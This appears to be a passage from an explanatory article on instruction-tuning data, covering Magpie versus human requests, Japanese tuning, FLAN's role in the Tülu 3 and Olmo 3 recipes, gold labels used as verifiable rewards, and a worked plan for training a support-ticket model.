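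Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.82 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, after training on Llama's answers and 6.40 after training on Gemma's. It scored 6.40 after training on the best of three Magpie datasets and 5.13 after training on UltraChat.

These datasets differ in size, so the researchers also matched the number of examples. In both rows of the next table, the same model answered the human requests and Magpie's.

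| Model that wrote the answers | Examples in each set | Magpie's requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

The researchers slightly overstate their case when they attribute these gaps entirely to the requests, because they reduced their own sets by having a model score every example and keeping the best. The selected 200,000 examples with Gemma's answers did slightly better than the full set (6.50 against 6.40). Some of the advantage may therefore come from having 450,000 examples to choose from, although large chat logs do make that possible.

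Human requests also scored higher than the strongest Magpie dataset with Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B as students, but lower with OLMo 2 13B (6.49 against 6.85). With OLMo, human requests scored higher on the first turn of each test conversation but much lower on the second. Ma and colleagues had kept only opening messages, while the Magpie set contains longer conversations, so the OLMo result is more likely due to that choice than to a weakness of human requests.

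### Following Japanese instructions without knowing Japan

Ma and colleagues then machine-translated the requests into Japanese and had the same two models answer them in Japanese. Four of the five students scored higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench than the versions their developers had tuned. All five also beat students trained on a Japanese Self-Instruct dataset that GPT-4 had written.

Llama's answers had made the better training data in English, but in Japanese Gemma's were better for every student. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 5.64 when trained on Gemma's answers and 5.05 when trained on Llama's. A developer working in a new language should therefore test generators in that language, since an English ranking may not hold.

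To see what the Japanese training had taught, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Swallow, a version of that model with further pretraining on Japanese text. They tuned both on the Japanese data with Gemma's answers. Llama 3.1 8B learned to handle writing, role-play and science questions in Japanese, which need either no factual knowledge or knowledge that is much the same everywhere, but it remained clearly weaker than Swallow in the humanities category, which includes Japanese history, finance and social manners. Tuning alone also barely changed its results on academic tasks in Japanese.

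The researchers conclude that instruction tuning lets a model follow requests in a new language but doesn't supply culture-specific knowledge. This fits the other evidence that models learn form faster than facts from tuning. But the requests were translations of what people had typed in English, and probably few of those were about Japanese etiquette. The model might have learned more about Japanese culture from requests written by Japanese users, with answers based on Japanese sources, but the researchers didn't test this.

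### Templated data in open training recipes

Most companies don't publish their training data, so the best view of current practice comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its full recipes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute trained Llama 3.1 to follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers a model that the institute trained from scratch, including Olmo 3 Think, a version that reasons before it answers.

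In these recipes, midtraining comes between pretraining and instruction tuning, and continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of selected text. Preference training trains the model on a better and a worse answer to the same request, making the better one more likely.

| Recipe and stage | FLAN data kept | Who writes the answers in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, instruction tuning | 89,982 of 939,344 examples (9.6%) | People for some, including FLAN's labels; models for most, often GPT-4o |
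| Tülu 3, preference training | 12,141 prompts | Tülu 3 itself and other models |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 5 billion of 100 billion tokens (5%) | FLAN's labels; models for most other instruction data |
| Olmo 3 Think, instruction tuning | None | Models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference training | 19,660 prompts | Models |

FLAN's influence on Tülu 3 is smaller than its 9.6% share of the examples suggests, because Lambert and colleagues weight every output token equally. If FLAN's answers average 31 tokens, as in the earlier sample of Flan V2, and the other answers average 300, FLAN supplies about 1% of the tokens used to compute the loss.

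A model generated about 30% of Tülu 3's tuning examples specifically for the dataset. To vary them, the researchers gave the model one of roughly 250,000 short descriptions of people each time, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a maths problem, a programming task or an instruction with exact constraints to suit that person. Without this data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score for following exact instructions fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Removing the WildChat conversations cut the win rate on open-ended requests from 12.4% to 7.5%. None of the published ablations removes FLAN alone, so its contribution to the final model is unknown.

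Olmo 3 moves FLAN's answers from instruction tuning to midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues kept them because short trial runs showed gains on question answering. Bare labels make sense at that stage because the model isn't yet learning how to talk to users. Preference training uses only FLAN's prompts, and models write both answers in each pair.

Using instruction data this early requires a plainer format. When the researchers left in the special markers that separate a user's message from the reply, the model began producing them in its answers. Its score on school maths problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer extract the answers. The researchers replaced the markers with blank lines.

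FLAN was also among the sources most contaminated with test questions in the midtraining data, because its templates wrap public benchmarks, sometimes including whole validation or test sets. To decontaminate the data for DROP, a reading test, the researchers removed more than 60,000 training examples from FLAN and other sources, and DROP scores fell noticeably afterwards. This doesn't prove the earlier scores came from memorized answers, because the removal also took away legitimate practice on the same kind of question.

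### Gold labels as rewards

A labelled dataset has a second use, in which the model never sees the gold label as text to imitate. The model writes its own answer, software compares the result with the label, and a match earns a reward. Lambert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

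and training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage. The second term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Without a penalty, a model can gain reward in ways that damage its other abilities.

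Suppose a training problem reads "A baker fills 12 boxes with 6 rolls each and has 5 left over. How many rolls are there?" and its gold label is 77. If the model imitates the label, the loss depends only on the probability it gives to "77" straight after the question. At a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9, and training pushes the model to produce the number without any working. If the model imitates a person's written solution instead, it has to match that person's wording token by token.

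Suppose the label serves as a reward and the model writes four solutions of its own. Two reach 77 by different routes and receive a reward of 10 each. One leaves out the leftover rolls and gets 72, another subtracts them and gets 67, and both receive 0. The average reward is 5, so in a simplified version of the method, training makes the two correct solutions more likely and the other two less likely. This reinforces the model's own successful methods without requiring any particular wording.

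Wrong labels also affect imitation and reward-based training differently. If the dataset's makers had wrongly recorded 78 as the answer, imitation would push the model towards 78 every time. With rewards, all four solutions would receive no reward, and the model would learn little from their identical scores. This protection is much weaker in classification, where a model choosing among three labels will often pick the incorrect label that was recorded and be rewarded for it.

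Lambert and colleagues used about 15,000 maths problems with recorded answers and another 15,000 requests with constraints that software can check, such as the number of paragraphs. Even a small dataset can support a lot of training, because the model writes new solutions on each pass. In one experiment, it went through 7,473 problems about 13 times.

The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 on school maths and from 42.0 to 43.7 on harder problems, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on school maths. Ettinger and colleagues later reported larger gains after extending the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps. Its score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 47.6 to 68.1 on one test of following exact instructions. Its win rate on open-ended requests fell from 74.2% to 69.1%, which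 suggests that training on tasks with checkable answers can weaken other abilities. The rewards also covered programming and general chat, so gold labels don't account for all of the change.

### A worked choice for a support team

Suppose a company wants a model to sort support tickets into twelve categories and draft replies. Its staff have already labelled 5,000 tickets, and it has a few hundred dollars to spend in addition to staff time.

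The team should first set aside 500 recent tickets for testing and have two people check every label. If many of their labels differ, the categories need clearer definitions before any training. With 500 tickets and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way.

The other 4,500 tickets can go into a single classification template that lists the twelve categories with a short definition of each. Varied templates help a model handle unfamiliar wording, but one is enough here because the company's own software will write the prompt and can use the same words every time. There is no reason to have a model label these tickets again.

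The tickets are real human requests, so the team can follow Ma and colleagues and have a strong model answer perhaps 2,000 of them, after removing names and account numbers. This should cost well under $100 at current prices. The team should choose a generator whose terms allow this use. The generator's prompt should include the relevant help page and, if there is one, the reply that staff sent. The student model's prompt should also include the help page, both in training and in use, so that the model doesn't learn to state refund deadlines from memory.

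Some situations will be missing from the 2,000 tickets. *EXPLORE-INSTRUCT* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to fill such gaps within a narrow field. A model splits a task into smaller ones, splits those again, and writes requests for each. For text rewriting, 10,000 examples made this way contained 2,015 different verb–noun pairs, compared with 1,715 from a version of Self-Instruct and 8 from existing human-curated data. The support team could split "refund" into late, partial and disputed refunds and generate a few hundred tickets for the rare cases. The generated tickets should stay out of the test set, since real customers may write quite differently.

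Staff should check the facts in 200 of the drafted replies against the help pages, and in every draft that promises money or gives safety advice. Tone matters less at this stage because a reviewer can fix it quickly, whereas a wrong promise may bind the company.

The two kinds of data shouldn't simply be pooled. If a category name takes 3 tokens and a reply takes 150, the 4,500 classification examples supply only about 4% of the output tokens, so they would contribute little to the standard loss. The team could give classification more weight, but it is simpler to train two separate LoRA adapters on the same base model. The task is known for each request, so the software can load the right adapter, and training on one-word answers can't make the replies too short.

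The team could use the 4,500 labels as rewards, but shouldn't start there. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model took 192 GPU-hours for instruction tuning on 939,344 examples and 520 for reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts. The team's job is far smaller, but the extra compute would make sense only if classifying tickets took several steps of reasoning.

Before any training, the team can give an existing chat model the category definitions and a few solved tickets, then run it on the 500 test tickets. This result is the most likely to change the plan. If the model scores within about three points of a classifier trained on a first batch of 1,000 labelled tickets, and training on all 4,500 doesn't widen the gap, the team should drop the classification training and spend the money on checking replies.
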